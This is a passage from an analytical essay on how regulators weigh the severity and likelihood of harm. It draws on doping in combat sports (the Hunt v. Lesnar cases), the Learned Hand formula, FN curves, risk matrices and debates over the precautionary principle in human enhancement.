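The case returned to Dorsey, who ruled against Hunt again in 2023, this time on the evidence. Hunt argued in effect that the clomiphene was like brass knuckles. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, someone who agrees to a fist fight has not agreed to face brass knuckles or a knife. Consent usually covers slightly more force than expected, but not much greater force. This amounts to a threshold for severity alone, because the likelihood of a blow no longer matters once it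 has landed.

Hunt struggled to show that Lesnar had used any extra force. Mike Israetel, an athletic coach, gave an expert opinion that steroids increase strength, speed and endurance, and that the clomiphene implied Lesnar had recently taken them. But Hunt had no evidence that Lesnar was unusually strong that night. He had also testified that Lesnar did not injure him, that he did not need a doctor, and that the fight was "even".

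By the hearing, his lawyer had fallen back on a simpler argument, that nobody consents to fight a cheat. Dorsey replied that breaking a rule cancels consent only if the breach meaningfully changes the physical contact. She contrasted Hunt's case with two others. In one, an adult coach broke a schoolboy footballer's arm while demonstrating a tackle. In the other, a mechanical bull threw a customer after the nightclub had promised a mild ride. Courts let both claims proceed because the force may have gone well beyond what the plaintiff had agreed to.

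Her answer also weakens an argument that Combat Sports Law made while Hunt's suit was pending. In its example, a clean fighter suffers a career-ending brain injury in a bout against a secret doper. If the doper's fraud cancels the fighter's consent, the argument goes, the whole bout is a battery, and the fighter need not prove that the drug caused his injury. He would have the damage that Hunt lacked, but on Dorsey's reasoning he would still have to show that the doping changed the contact.

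Hunt appealed again, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the result on a different ground in *Mark Hunt v. Zuffa LLC* (2025). The judges found that Hunt had no evidence of any physical, emotional, economic or reputational damage from the defendants' conduct. They did not decide whether he had consented to fight a doped opponent. Hunt then petitioned the US Supreme Court (2025) without a lawyer. The UFC and White filed a waiver on 13 October 2025, and Lesnar filed his own *Waiver* (2025) three days later.

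### Consent in English law

English courts have not considered the question. Patel and colleagues explain that England has no specific crime of doping in sport, though supplying steroids can bring a prison sentence of up to 14 years. Boxing is an exception to the ordinary law on violence. According to The Conversation, nineteenth-century judges allowed it because it seemed tamer than the bare-knuckle fights they wanted to end, and it has remained an exception because it is popular and has rules that limit the danger.

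In *R v Barnes* (2004), the leading case on consent in sport, the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction of a footballer who had seriously injured an opponent's leg with a high sliding tackle. Players accept some risk of injury from foul play as well as fair play, so breaking the rules is not automatically a crime. A player becomes criminally liable for conduct beyond what opponents can reasonably be expected to have consented to. To decide whether conduct goes that far, judges consider the sport, the level of force, how far the player departed from the rules, and the player's state of mind.

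*Barnes* concerned a tackle made during play, whereas a fighter who dopes cheats before the fight begins. The Conversation compares doping to the case of Luis Resto, an American boxer who went to prison for assault after he replaced the padding in his gloves with plaster for a fight in 1983. His opponent, Billy Collins Jr, had plainly not agreed to that. Drugs are harder to classify because inspection can show what a glove would do to a face, but not how much force a drug added to a punch.

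Patel and colleagues see two ways a doped fighter's blows might fall outside an opponent's consent. One is that the blows land with greater force. A boxer agrees to be hit as hard as a trained, drug-free opponent of that weight can hit, and might say that this consent doesn't cover a punch strengthened by steroids. The prosecution would then have to prove that the extra force caused the injury, even though the same punch from a clean boxer might have caused it too. Patel and colleagues call this "genuinely difficult" to prove medically or forensically, and describe this argument as largely theoretical.

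Doping may also make athletes lose control. Some performance-enhancing drugs are associated with aggression and poor impulse control, and a fighter on one might keep punching after the bell or ignore the referee. Patel and colleagues raise the same problem here, that adrenaline or frustration could explain the behaviour just as well. But a prosecutor may not need to show that the drug caused a punch, because a punch that is late and violent enough falls outside the opponent's consent whatever prompted it. The drug's role matters more to a sports body deciding whether a ban would make such punches rarer.

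A civil claim might be easier. Patel and colleagues say that in England, once the injured fighter has shown that the punch was deliberate and landed, the other fighter must prove consent. In Nevada, the injured fighter must prove lack of consent. An English defendant would therefore have to persuade the court his opponent had agreed to drug-enhanced blows, which is harder than producing a signed contract.

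Patel and colleagues still doubt that such a case will reach court soon, partly because fighters regard suing one another as a worse betrayal than doping. The boxer Devin Haney sued Ryan Garcia, who had fought him with a banned drug in his system, but dropped the case after a backlash. Patel and colleagues see little reason to criminalise doping in general, and suggest instead that courts could recognise that deliberate doping may undermine the consent that makes a fight lawful. They also say that anti-doping rules in combat sports exist partly to protect opponents from enhanced force. That purpose is sensible, but WADA's criteria do not mention it.

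### Do doped fighters injure their opponents more?

These arguments are about what a drug might do to an opponent. No published study appears to have measured whether doped fighters injure opponents more often or more severely than clean fighters do.

Researchers have studied related questions. *How Risky Is Mixed Martial Arts?*, from February 2026, reports 127 injuries among 75 athletes, or 1.4 per 1,000 hours of exposure. The researchers classified 33 of the injuries as severe and two as catastrophic. These figures help establish a baseline, but they don't measure how much an opponent's drug use adds to it. Myléus, Morales and colleagues (2026) looked at which fighters are likely to dope in *Factors associated with potential doping behavior among Swedish combat sport athletes*. A 2022 review, *Exploratory Systematic Review of Mixed Martial Arts*, reports doping among UFC fighters and self-reported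 steroid use among regional ones. Štyriak, Hadža and colleagues (2023) began their review of combat sports research, *Effectiveness of Protective Measures and Rules in Reducing the Incidence of Injuries*, by observing that nobody knows how well even ordinary precautions work.

Researchers could try to compare injuries in bouts with and without a doped fighter, since testing agencies record failed tests and injured fighters receive medical suspensions. Suppose one bout in ten leaves an opponent seriously injured, and doping doubles that rate. A study of about 200 bouts of each kind would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If doping raised the rate only from 10 to 12 percent, the study would need about 3,800 bouts of each kind to have the same chance.

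The groups would also be hard to separate. Lesnar passed six tests before he failed two, so some of the supposedly clean fighters would have been doping. Fighters who dope may also train harder or be more ruthless, which could explain the extra injuries. Researchers could count the punches that landed and record where they landed, much as Braga and Cook did with gunshot wounds, to see whether a doped fighter's punches did more damage.

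Without such a study, the argument that doping adds danger rests on how the drugs work. Besides making each punch heavier, they might improve a fighter's endurance and let him throw more punches, which raises the number of attempts in the three-factor formula. Some opponents might even be better off, because a quick knockout can spare them two more rounds of blows to the head. Doping still seems more likely than not to add danger overall, but nobody knows how much.

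### Are other dangers to fighters more important?

Sherdog's *The Real Life-and-Death Question About MMA Health and Safety*, an opinion piece written soon after UFC 200, argues that alarm about doping distracts from what kills fighters. Douglas Dedge, who died after a bout in Ukraine in 1998, was undertrained and had been blacking out in the gym. Sam Vasquez died in 2007 after a regulated bout in Texas, and two more fighters died in South Carolina within about two years of each other. The columnist attributes none of these deaths to drugs and says the common factor in MMA deaths is poor or absent medical and regulatory oversight. He adds that fighters take drugs mainly to train harder and recover faster, and that nobody died in Pride, a promotion that had no drug-testing policy.

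The objection is a good one about priorities. If a promoter has money for either a ringside doctor or another round of drug tests, the doctor may well save more lives. But the column is weak evidence that doping is harmless to opponents. The columnist gives no test results for the surviving fighters, and he concedes that somebody has probably already died after fighting a steroid user. Pride's record proves little either, because even 600 bouts without a death would be consistent with a death rate as high as 1 in 200.

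Patel and colleagues also offer a reply based on consent, in support of their legal argument. Fighters accept the ordinary dangers of their sport, but a secret doper exposes an opponent to a risk that the opponent did not accept. On this view, an injury from a drug-enhanced punch is worse than an equally severe injury from a clean one, because it also wrongs the person who suffers it. A regulator who multiplied severity by likelihood, or judged the two separately, would miss this difference unless they counted the lack of consent as part of the severity.

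But real fighters don't divide the risks so neatly. A novice who boxes where there is no ambulance may not know how dangerous that is, so it is doubtful that he accepted the danger. Hunt, by contrast, had already fought two men who failed drug tests. Before the fight, he suspected Lesnar of doping and knew about the exemption from four months of testing. In 2022 the boxer Chris Eubank Jr was reportedly happy to fight Conor Benn even after Benn had failed two drug tests. The reply from consent is strongest when the opponent had no reason to suspect doping. It would not apply if both fighters openly agreed to use drugs, even though their punches would be just as hard.

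### Proving a cause and limiting a risk

After Lesnar's bout with Hunt, the Nevada Athletic Commission punished Lesnar for doping, but the courts found that he owed Hunt nothing. The results differed because the commission only had to find that Lesnar had broken a rule, while Hunt had to prove that the doping had changed what happened to him.

A rule made in advance can rest on evidence that a drug raises risk across many bouts, even if nobody can tell which injuries it caused. Suppose again that doping raises the chance of serious injury to an opponent from 10 to 12 percent. Over 10,000 bouts with a doped fighter, there would be about 1,200 serious injuries instead of 1,000. If the drug prevented no injuries and did not worsen those that would have happened anyway, it caused 200 of the 1,200, so the chance that it caused any particular injury is about 17 percent. A civil court normally asks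 whether something more likely than not caused the harm, so all 1,200 claimants would lose if these figures were their only evidence. The drug would have to more than double the risk before any of them could win on the figures alone, and a criminal court would require stronger proof.

A sports body has good reason to prevent those 200 injuries, even without knowing who would have been hurt. Drink-driving laws work the same way, since the police don't have to show that alcohol caused a crash. So the failure of Hunt's lawsuit is poor evidence that doping is safe for opponents, and it is no argument against a ban.

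The sports body still needs some reason to think that doping raises the risk. In combat sports it has a plausible mechanism but no measurements, so it cannot say whether the true rise is closer to 2 percent or 50 percent. That may be enough to justify a restriction, because fighters as a group would gain little from doping beyond some help recovering from injuries.

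## Is it enough to multiply severity by likelihood?

A sports body that bans a drug to prevent 200 serious injuries in 10,000 bouts is relying on expected harm. The best reason to do this is that, over the many decisions regulators make, expected harm comes close to the harm people actually suffer.

Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two precautions at each of 1,000 factories. One removes a yearly 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills ten people, which saves 0.1 lives a year on average. The other removes a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50, which saves 0.05 lives a year. If the regulator always chose the second precaution because 50 deaths are worse than ten, it would save about 50 lives a year instead of about 100.

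### Feinberg's rules

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg came to a similar view by asking what a legislature may make criminal. *Harm to Others*, the first volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1984), starts from Mill's harm principle, but a legislature can't decide from the principle alone how to treat harms that are minor or only moderately probable. Feinberg therefore adds what he calls "mediating maxims" in his summary of the book in *Harm to Self* (1986).

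Under his rules on risk, the graver a possible harm, the less probable it needs to be to justify prohibition, and the more probable it is, the less grave it needs to be. Gravity and probability together make up the size of the risk, which is then weighed against the value of the conduct to the person doing it and to others. A driver taking a dying passenger to hospital may reasonably run risks that a driver racing a friend may not.

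These rules specify which way each consideration should move the decision, but they don't include a formula for combining them. Multiplying severity by likelihood fits the rules, and so does squaring the severity before multiplying. Separate thresholds for severity and likelihood don't fit, because once a harm passes the severity threshold, making it ten times worse doesn't lower the likelihood needed to justify a restriction.

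Feinberg does allow one threshold, the legal *de minimis* rule, under which the law ignores trivial harms. He also counts a setback as a harm under the harm principle only if it wrongs the person who suffers it. A boxer who agreed to be punched therefore has no complaint under the principle, however much the punch hurt.

Probability is also hard to apply when most instances of an activity hurt nobody. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* (1978), Feinberg gives drinking alcohol and owning firearms as examples. Permitting them for everyone increases total harm, but a blanket ban also blocks harmless and beneficial uses. Licensing is the obvious compromise, but he warns that it often has severe difficulties of its own. Many enhancements involve the same tradeoff between preventing harm and allowing harmless or beneficial uses.

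### The Learned Hand formula

An American judge, Learned Hand, had expressed much the same considerations in algebra almost forty years earlier. In January 1944, a tug's crew were moving barges in New York harbour when a row of six broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the row broke loose, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

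The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for not taking a precaution if

B < P × L

Hand gave no figures for this. Suppose an attendant costs $20 a day and losing the barge and its cargo would cost $25,000. If a busy day brings a 1 in 500 chance of a leak that would sink the barge unless someone noticed it, the expected loss without an attendant is $50. The owner should therefore pay for one, assuming the attendant would always save the barge. In a quiet harbour where the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is $5 and the owner can do without an attendant.

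A precaution's value is the amount by which it reduces the expected loss. If the attendant would save the barge only half the time, he is worth $25 on the busy day, barely more than he costs. The burden also includes his lost freedom to go ashore, since Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that it was fair to expect someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless he had an excuse.

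Hand's formula corrects one fault in a fixed limit on expected harm. A rule that restricts everything above 75 units a year does not account for what people would lose by the restriction. Hand's limit rises with the burden, much as Feinberg's rises with the value of the conduct. Even someone who accepts multiplying severity by likelihood therefore cannot justify a restriction by the product alone.

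Putting a price on the harm is harder. Simons, in *Negligence*, discusses what he calls a mythical example, named after a real car, the Ford Pinto. The manufacturer could prevent 180 deaths from burns and 180 serious burn injuries by strengthening the fuel tanks of 12.5 million vehicles for $11 each. The total cost is $137.5 million, so Hand's formula requires the repair if one death and one serious burn are together valued at more than about $764,000. The chance of a preventable death in any one vehicle is only about 1 in 69,000. Waisman, in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, observes that lawyers widely accept balancing burden, probability and severity, but disagree about where to draw the line.

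### What the product hides about remedies

In Hand's own case, the attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking away. The tug's crew had taken charge of the mooring lines, and Hand saw no reason to think they would have listened to the attendant, who could only have called for the pumps afterwards. His presence would have reduced the severity of the accident but not its likelihood, so the owner could recover everything for the collision but only two-thirds for the sinking.

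A regulator who knows only the expected harm from each enhancement may not be able to tell where a safety measure would help. Suppose two enhancements each cause 100 units of harm a year, one through ten events of 10 units and the other through five events of 20. A measure that limits the harm of any event to 12 units would not reduce the harm from the first enhancement, but would cut the harm from the second to 60 units.

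This matters because a ban is rarely the only remedy. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* (Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues, 2024) quotes Feinberg's condition that no other means would probably be as effective "at no greater cost to other values". To apply that condition to boxing, a sports body would have to know whether drugs make punches heavier or more frequent.

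Multiplication becomes useful again, though, when there are several remedies to compare. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain, and HSE (2025) gives the example of a site that stores less of a hazardous substance and relies on deliveries by road tanker. The worst possible accident at the site gets smaller, but people along the road face a new danger. HSE wants companies to offset that added risk against the benefit. To do so, they have to put a rarer, larger accident and a more frequent, smaller one on the same scale.

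### Frequency and the number killed

Multiplying treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as equal to 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Many people think the single accident is worse, and some regulators have written that view into their rules.

Risk analysts often use an FN curve, a graph with the number of deaths, N, along the bottom. The height of the curve, F, is the expected number of accidents per year that kill at least N people. Suppose a plant has two possible accidents, one that kills one person and happens on average once in 200 years, and another that kills 100 people and happens on average once in 20,000 years. At N = 1, the curve's height is 0.00505 a year, the sum of the two frequencies. From N = 2 to N = 100 it is 0.00005, and beyond that it is zero.

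Adding up the curve's heights at N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the plant's expected harm of 0.01 deaths a year, half of it from each accident. The curve therefore gives the same figure as multiplying severity by likelihood, and also shows how many people would die in a single accident.

A regulator can then draw a limit line that the curve must not cross:

F = C ÷ N^α

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of a Dutch engineering textbook, calls C the base point, the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent α is the slope of the line when both scales rise in powers of ten. *Flood risk evaluation*, another teaching text, calls a line with a slope of 1 risk neutral, because an accident with ten times the deaths has to be ten times rarer. With a slope of 2, it has to be a hundred times rarer. A Dutch criterion for industrial installations, given in the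 same text, has a slope of 2 and a base point of 1 in 1,000 a year.

The British criterion is a single point instead of a line. Under HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), an accident that kills 50 or more people is an intolerable risk if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The table uses an assumed slope of 1 for Britain to compare the two countries at other death tolls.

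| Deaths in one accident | British limit per year (slope 1 assumed) | Dutch limit per year (slope 2) | How many times stricter the Dutch limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 |

The plant with two possible accidents would meet the British criterion, since its large accident is a quarter as likely as the criterion allows for 50 deaths. It would exceed the Dutch limit for 100 deaths by a factor of 500. *Societal risk criteria*, by the safety consultancy TÜV Rheinland, reports that national criteria differ by a factor of more than 100, and that the Dutch line is so strict that people question its merits.

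In practice, the gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. Burnup and Smith explain that there is usually a middle region between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, where a company must still make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. A British site that meets the criterion for 50 deaths must therefore still reduce its risk further where that is reasonably practicable. The criterion is also strict enough that, by HSE's estimate in the 2000s, about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites in Britain exceeded it.

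Britain also gives large accidents extra weight, but leaves the amount to judgement rather than fixing it with an exponent, as the Dutch line does. A company can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so the company sometimes has to pay even when B is greater than P × L. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on major accident hazards, says that the judgement of what is grossly disproportionate should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

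### Does a death count for more in a large accident?

The best argument for giving disasters extra weight is that they do damage beyond the deaths they cause. A thousand deaths in one town can overwhelm its hospitals and leave too few people to run it, whereas the same number spread over a country and a decade would not. HSE mentions the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed about 30 people. The crash led to a public inquiry, damaged confidence in the rail industry and its regulator, and forced major changes in HSE's costs and staffing.

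But these are further harms, and a regulator can add them to the accident's severity and still multiply by its likelihood. If 1,000 deaths in one town also cause 300 more because the hospitals are full, the accident's severity is 1,300 deaths. That is no reason to square the 1,000. When a company decides whether a precaution at its own site is worthwhile, HSE tells it to consider how many people might die but to leave out the wider political and social repercussions. HSE takes those into account when it designs the regulations.

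Another argument appeals to what the public wants. The UK government's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* begins from the finding that people fear some causes of death considerably more than others. If regulation should reflect these fears, a regulator might spend more to prevent the deaths people dread. But dreading a particular cause of death is different from dreading many people dying together. Someone may fear cancer more than a car crash, although both usually kill one or a few people at a time.

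The case against giving severity extra weight is that it can lead to more deaths. A slope of 2 has the same effect as squaring the deaths in each accident. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people then gets a weight of 100, while 50 separate accidents that are certain to happen and kill one person each get a combined weight of 50. Those 50 deaths count for less because they happen separately, so a regulator who used these weights and could prevent only one or the other would let 50 people die to avoid an expected 0.1 deaths.

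Dutch policy has been inconsistent about this. *How safe is safe enough?* points out that the Dutch criteria for industrial hazards give extra weight to accidents that kill many people, while the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences count every death equally. This is odd, because a flood can kill far more people than an accident at most factories. The same work argues against pressing for uniform criteria, on the ground that doing so confuses equity with efficiency.

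Equity may be a better reason than size to depart from the simple total. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) describes a method that adjusts each person's probability of harm before adding them up. If *n* people face probabilities p₁ to pₙ of losing one unit each, the weighted total is w(p₁) + … + w(pₙ), where w is the weighting function. With w(p) = p², for example, one person who is certain to die counts for 1, while 1,000 people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying count for only 0.001 in total, even though the expected number of deaths is one in both cases.

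This method can't distinguish a disaster from separate deaths, because it uses only each person's own probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 people die together gives the same weighted total as 1,000 people each facing an independent 1 in 1,000 risk. An FN curve shows how many people die at once, but not whether the same few workers bear all the risk. Expected harm shows neither the size of a disaster nor how the risk is distributed, so a regulator who cares about both needs this method and an FN curve.

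Giving extra weight to events with many deaths hardly matters for drugs in sport. Steroids kill their users one at a time, and a boxer has one opponent, so each fatal event involves one death, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. The extra weight would make a difference for an enhancement that could help one person kill hundreds.

### When the likelihood is a guess

Investigators can often describe a harm much better than they can estimate its likelihood. A doctor knows what a stroke does to a boxer, but nobody has measured whether fighting doped opponents makes a stroke more likely. Multiplying a well-understood severity by a poor estimate of likelihood produces a figure as unreliable as the estimate.

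*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* adds that the public may have good reason to doubt experts who give exact probabilities, because "it cannot be a criterion of rationality that one takes experts for infallible". People who seem to overreact to a small risk may suspect that somebody has miscalculated it.

A regulator can still multiply severity by likelihood when the likelihood is uncertain. Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people, and the regulator thinks its yearly probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 200, almost all of it from the higher figure, so the expected harm is about five deaths a year. Using 1 in 1,000 because it looks like the middle of the range would understate the expected harm as one death a year.

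The average still doesn't show how uncertain the likelihood is, which the regulator needs to know. If experience had firmly established a likelihood of 1 in 200, another study would be a waste of money. Here a good study would show whether the expected harm is ten deaths a year or 0.1, which might decide whether to restrict the activity at all. The regulator therefore has a reason to pay for the study, and perhaps to restrict the activity temporarily until the results arrive. Some precautionary principles go further and give likelihood little or no role when the possible harm is severe enough.

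Sometimes severity is harder to estimate than likelihood. Sports bodies can count failed drug tests fairly well, but researchers still disagree about whether a heart recovers after years of steroid use. In other fields, the number of deaths from a rare accident may be as hard to predict as its frequency. The case for showing the uncertainty applies to whichever estimate is less reliable.

### Risk matrices

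Many organisations already present severity and likelihood separately, in a risk matrix. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, each usually divided into three to eight bands. A team puts each danger in a cell whose colour shows how urgent the danger is, from green for acceptable to red for unacceptable.

Cox (2008) notes in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that people use risk matrices to assess risks in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, although hardly anyone has tested whether the matrices improve decisions. In a mathematical analysis, he finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, fewer than 10 percent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give very different risks the same rating or rate a smaller risk above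 a larger one.

A simple matrix shows the last problem. Likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each scale is divided at 0.5. Anything above 0.5 on both scales is red, anything above it on only one is yellow, and the rest is green.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Red |
| B | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 | Yellow |

Risk B is slightly less likely than risk A but nearly twice as severe, so its product of severity and likelihood is 50% larger. The matrix still ranks A higher because its cells have straight edges, while points with equal products lie along a curve. Any grid will cut across some of those curves. Using more bands makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

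The matrix's ranking is also wrong under two rules other than multiplying severity by likelihood. Squaring the severity puts B even further ahead, at 0.45 against 0.17, and a severity-only rule chooses B. Of the four ways to decide, only separate thresholds agree with the matrix.

Cox also warns that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more severe risks are the less likely ones. Suppose every risk on a list has a likelihood equal to 0.75 minus its severity. A risk with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 falls in the green cell and has a product of 0.14. One with severity 0.6 and likelihood 0.15 is yellow, and its product is 0.09. All the green risks on the list have products above 0.125 and all the yellow ones have products below it, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two colours backwards and does worse than a coin toss. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through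 Cox's proofs, points out that such negative correlations are common in practice. Minor accidents, for example, usually happen more often than disasters.

People also make mistakes when they use risk matrices. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of matrices in the oil industry, found that most of the papers it examined coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) cites a case from Cox in which a matrix based on an American military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

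Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices have many limitations but defends them as a quick way to get results from a workshop and display them concisely. He also complains that Cox's paper uses an inferior example of how to define severity. A better example might avoid some of the confusion, but it would not change the geometry. If the team has numbers, it could plot each risk as a point on the same two axes, which would be just as easy to read and would preserve the difference between 0.55 and 1.0. If it has only words such as "remote" and "severe", a matrix may be a reasonable way to start a discussion, but not to decide what to restrict.

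### Two numbers and one limit

The problems with risk matrices come from dividing severity and likelihood into bands and then ranking risks by band. A regulator can report the two separately without doing either, by publishing the expected number of events a year, the harm from a typical event and from the worst plausible one, and a range for each estimate. It can then multiply likelihood by severity. Readers who disagree with the weight given to a large accident can redo the calculation, which they couldn't do from the total alone.

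Separate thresholds for likelihood and severity discard information, as a matrix does. If a restriction requires both to exceed 0.5, risk A meets the test and risk B does not, although B has the highest severity on the scale and is almost as likely as A. B would still fail the test if its likelihood were 0.499.

People can also get around a threshold by dividing a risk into parts. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident each year. A company with ten plants, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance, meets the limit at every plant, but the chance of a fatal accident at one or more of them is about 1 in 200. The total expected harm is the same whether the company reports its plants together or separately, provided that someone adds up the separate figures.

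The British criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people is also a pair of thresholds. On its own it would be absurd, because a plant that killed 49 people every year would satisfy it. It works because HSE also limits the risk to any one person and expects companies to keep reducing risks below those limits. If a regulator added enough pairs, for 10 deaths, 100 deaths and so on, they would form a limit line on an FN curve. The regulator would then accept a lower likelihood for each higher severity, as Feinberg's rules require.

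## Can a grave enough harm justify a restriction however unlikely it is?

A regulator who uses a limit line on an FN curve still has to estimate how likely each accident is. Under a severity-only rule, the regulator skips that step.

Some opponents of human enhancement leave out its benefits, which is easy to confuse with ignoring the likelihood of harm. A regulator could estimate that likelihood carefully and still ignore what people would lose under a ban. Another might weigh the benefits against the worst possible outcome without considering how likely that outcome is.

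In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) asks whether opponents of bioenhancement can justify leaving its benefits out of their arguments. Bioenhancement is the use of drugs and other biotechnology to improve people who are already healthy. Critics such as Francis Fukuyama, Leon Kass and Michael Sandel object that it is unnatural, or that it expresses a wish for mastery over oneself, but they do not weigh these objections against its benefits. The philosopher Allen Buchanan infers that they hold what he calls the conclusive reasons view, which is that the reasons against accepting bioenhancement outweigh all the reasons for it, and that this is obvious without weighing them.

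Douglas thinks these critics have chosen weak reasons, because none clearly involves harm to other people, so a liberal who accepts something like Mill's harm principle can dismiss them. He builds a stronger case for the critics, using only harms to others, and tests whether it is conclusive.

### Five ways to harm other people

Enhancements raise the potential for harm most directly when people use them to harm others deliberately. The US Air Force has approved modafinil, a drug that may help people function without sleep, for its pilots. If the drug makes pilots fight better, it will probably increase the harm to their opponents. Enhanced people can also harm others by outcompeting them in sport or in an exam.

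Enhancement may also lead to coercion. It can put pressure on rivals to enhance themselves, as doping does in sport, and a government that sees how productive enhanced workers are might make the drug compulsory. Douglas points out that belief in the productivity gains from primary schooling helped make school compulsory.

Some enhancements might weaken what keeps people from hurting each other. A soldier who took a drug to forget what he had done could commit atrocities repeatedly without the trauma that might otherwise stop him. A ruthless businessman might suppress his own altruism to become more efficient.

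The last and strangest way is for ordinary people to become liable to a harm that it was previously wrong to inflict on them. Most people think it permissible to exclude children from voting, partly because politics is too complicated for them. If some people became vastly more intelligent than the rest, they might be entitled to set up institutions that ordinary adults could not understand, and to exclude them from voting for the same reason.

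Douglas does not estimate how severe or likely any of these harms is, and they differ enormously. Losing a university place to a student on modafinil is far less serious than an atrocity.

He also sees two reasons why the list might not justify rejecting bioenhancement as a whole. A government could accept the practice in general and prohibit only the harmful kinds. And some of the harms may not give anyone a reason to avoid enhancement. Suppose Jane can't afford the textbook that her classmates use, but can get a drug that helps her study. Taking it makes her classmates less competitive, but they already had an unfair advantage.

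Douglas then sets both doubts aside for the sake of argument. Even if enhancement harms others, it may also benefit them by lowering prices, speeding up science and helping to deal with pandemics and climate change. Anyone who rejects enhancement without weighing these benefits against the harm needs a principle that justifies doing so.

### The precautionary principles

The precautionary principle, which grew out of environmental policy, is the obvious candidate for justifying such a restriction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains part of its appeal with the case of asbestos. People dismissed early warnings because nobody had yet proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time someone had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

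The precautionary principle has many versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin is more demanding, because it calls for precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

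Douglas argues that principles about uncertainty and the burden of proof don't help the critics of enhancement. They affect how a government works out the risks and benefits, but not what it should do once it has them. He considers two principles that do:

- Under the strong precautionary principle, a government should not pursue a policy that carries a serious risk, whatever its expected benefits.
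- Under the weak precautionary principle, a government should give the risks of each policy more weight than the benefits.

Douglas notes that the seriousness of a risk usually depends on how severe the outcome would be, though the likelihood of that outcome might also matter. If likelihood plays no part, then under the strong principle a restriction depends only on the severity of the possible harm, and the benefits of the enhancement are not counted.

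### When every option is dangerous

Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow a drug that makes scientists better at their work. If it allows the drug, a scientist might use it to develop a weapon that kills millions, but without the drug, other scientists might not find a vaccine in time for a pandemic that also kills millions.

The government could apply the strong principle only to the proposal to allow the drug. It would then ban the drug, even if the pandemic were a much greater danger. Or it could apply the principle to both options, which would then rule out both allowing the drug and banning it. Douglas, who takes this objection from the philosopher Neil Manson and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, calls it "devastating". He thinks both options probably carry serious risks in the case of bioenhancement. Under a ban, people may fail to solve climate change in time, or may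 take enhancers underground without proper safeguards.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes the objection broader because he thinks nearly any regulation creates risks of its own. He thinks the strong principle is paralysing because it forbids "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", and that it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they tend to fear new technology more than nature, and losses more than missed gains.

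Manson's version is about mere possibility. Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) reports that he compares a severity-only rule, which he calls the "catastrophe principle", with Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief in God as a precaution against eternal suffering, but for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Similarly, if the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, the mere possibility that the precaution will cause one is enough to forbid it.

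Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein has attacked a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the harms from regulating and from not regulating are seldom equal. This is a fair reply to the claim that the principle always leads to paralysis. If a drug might kill thousands and a ban would cause nothing worse than some tiredness, a regulator who considered only severity would ban the drug.

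But the reply doesn't help a government that has to choose between risking a weapon and risking a pandemic. To choose, it needs to know that the chance of the weapon is, say, 1 in 10,000 and the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 100. A rule that considers only severity ignores these probabilities, even though they are all that distinguishes the two options.

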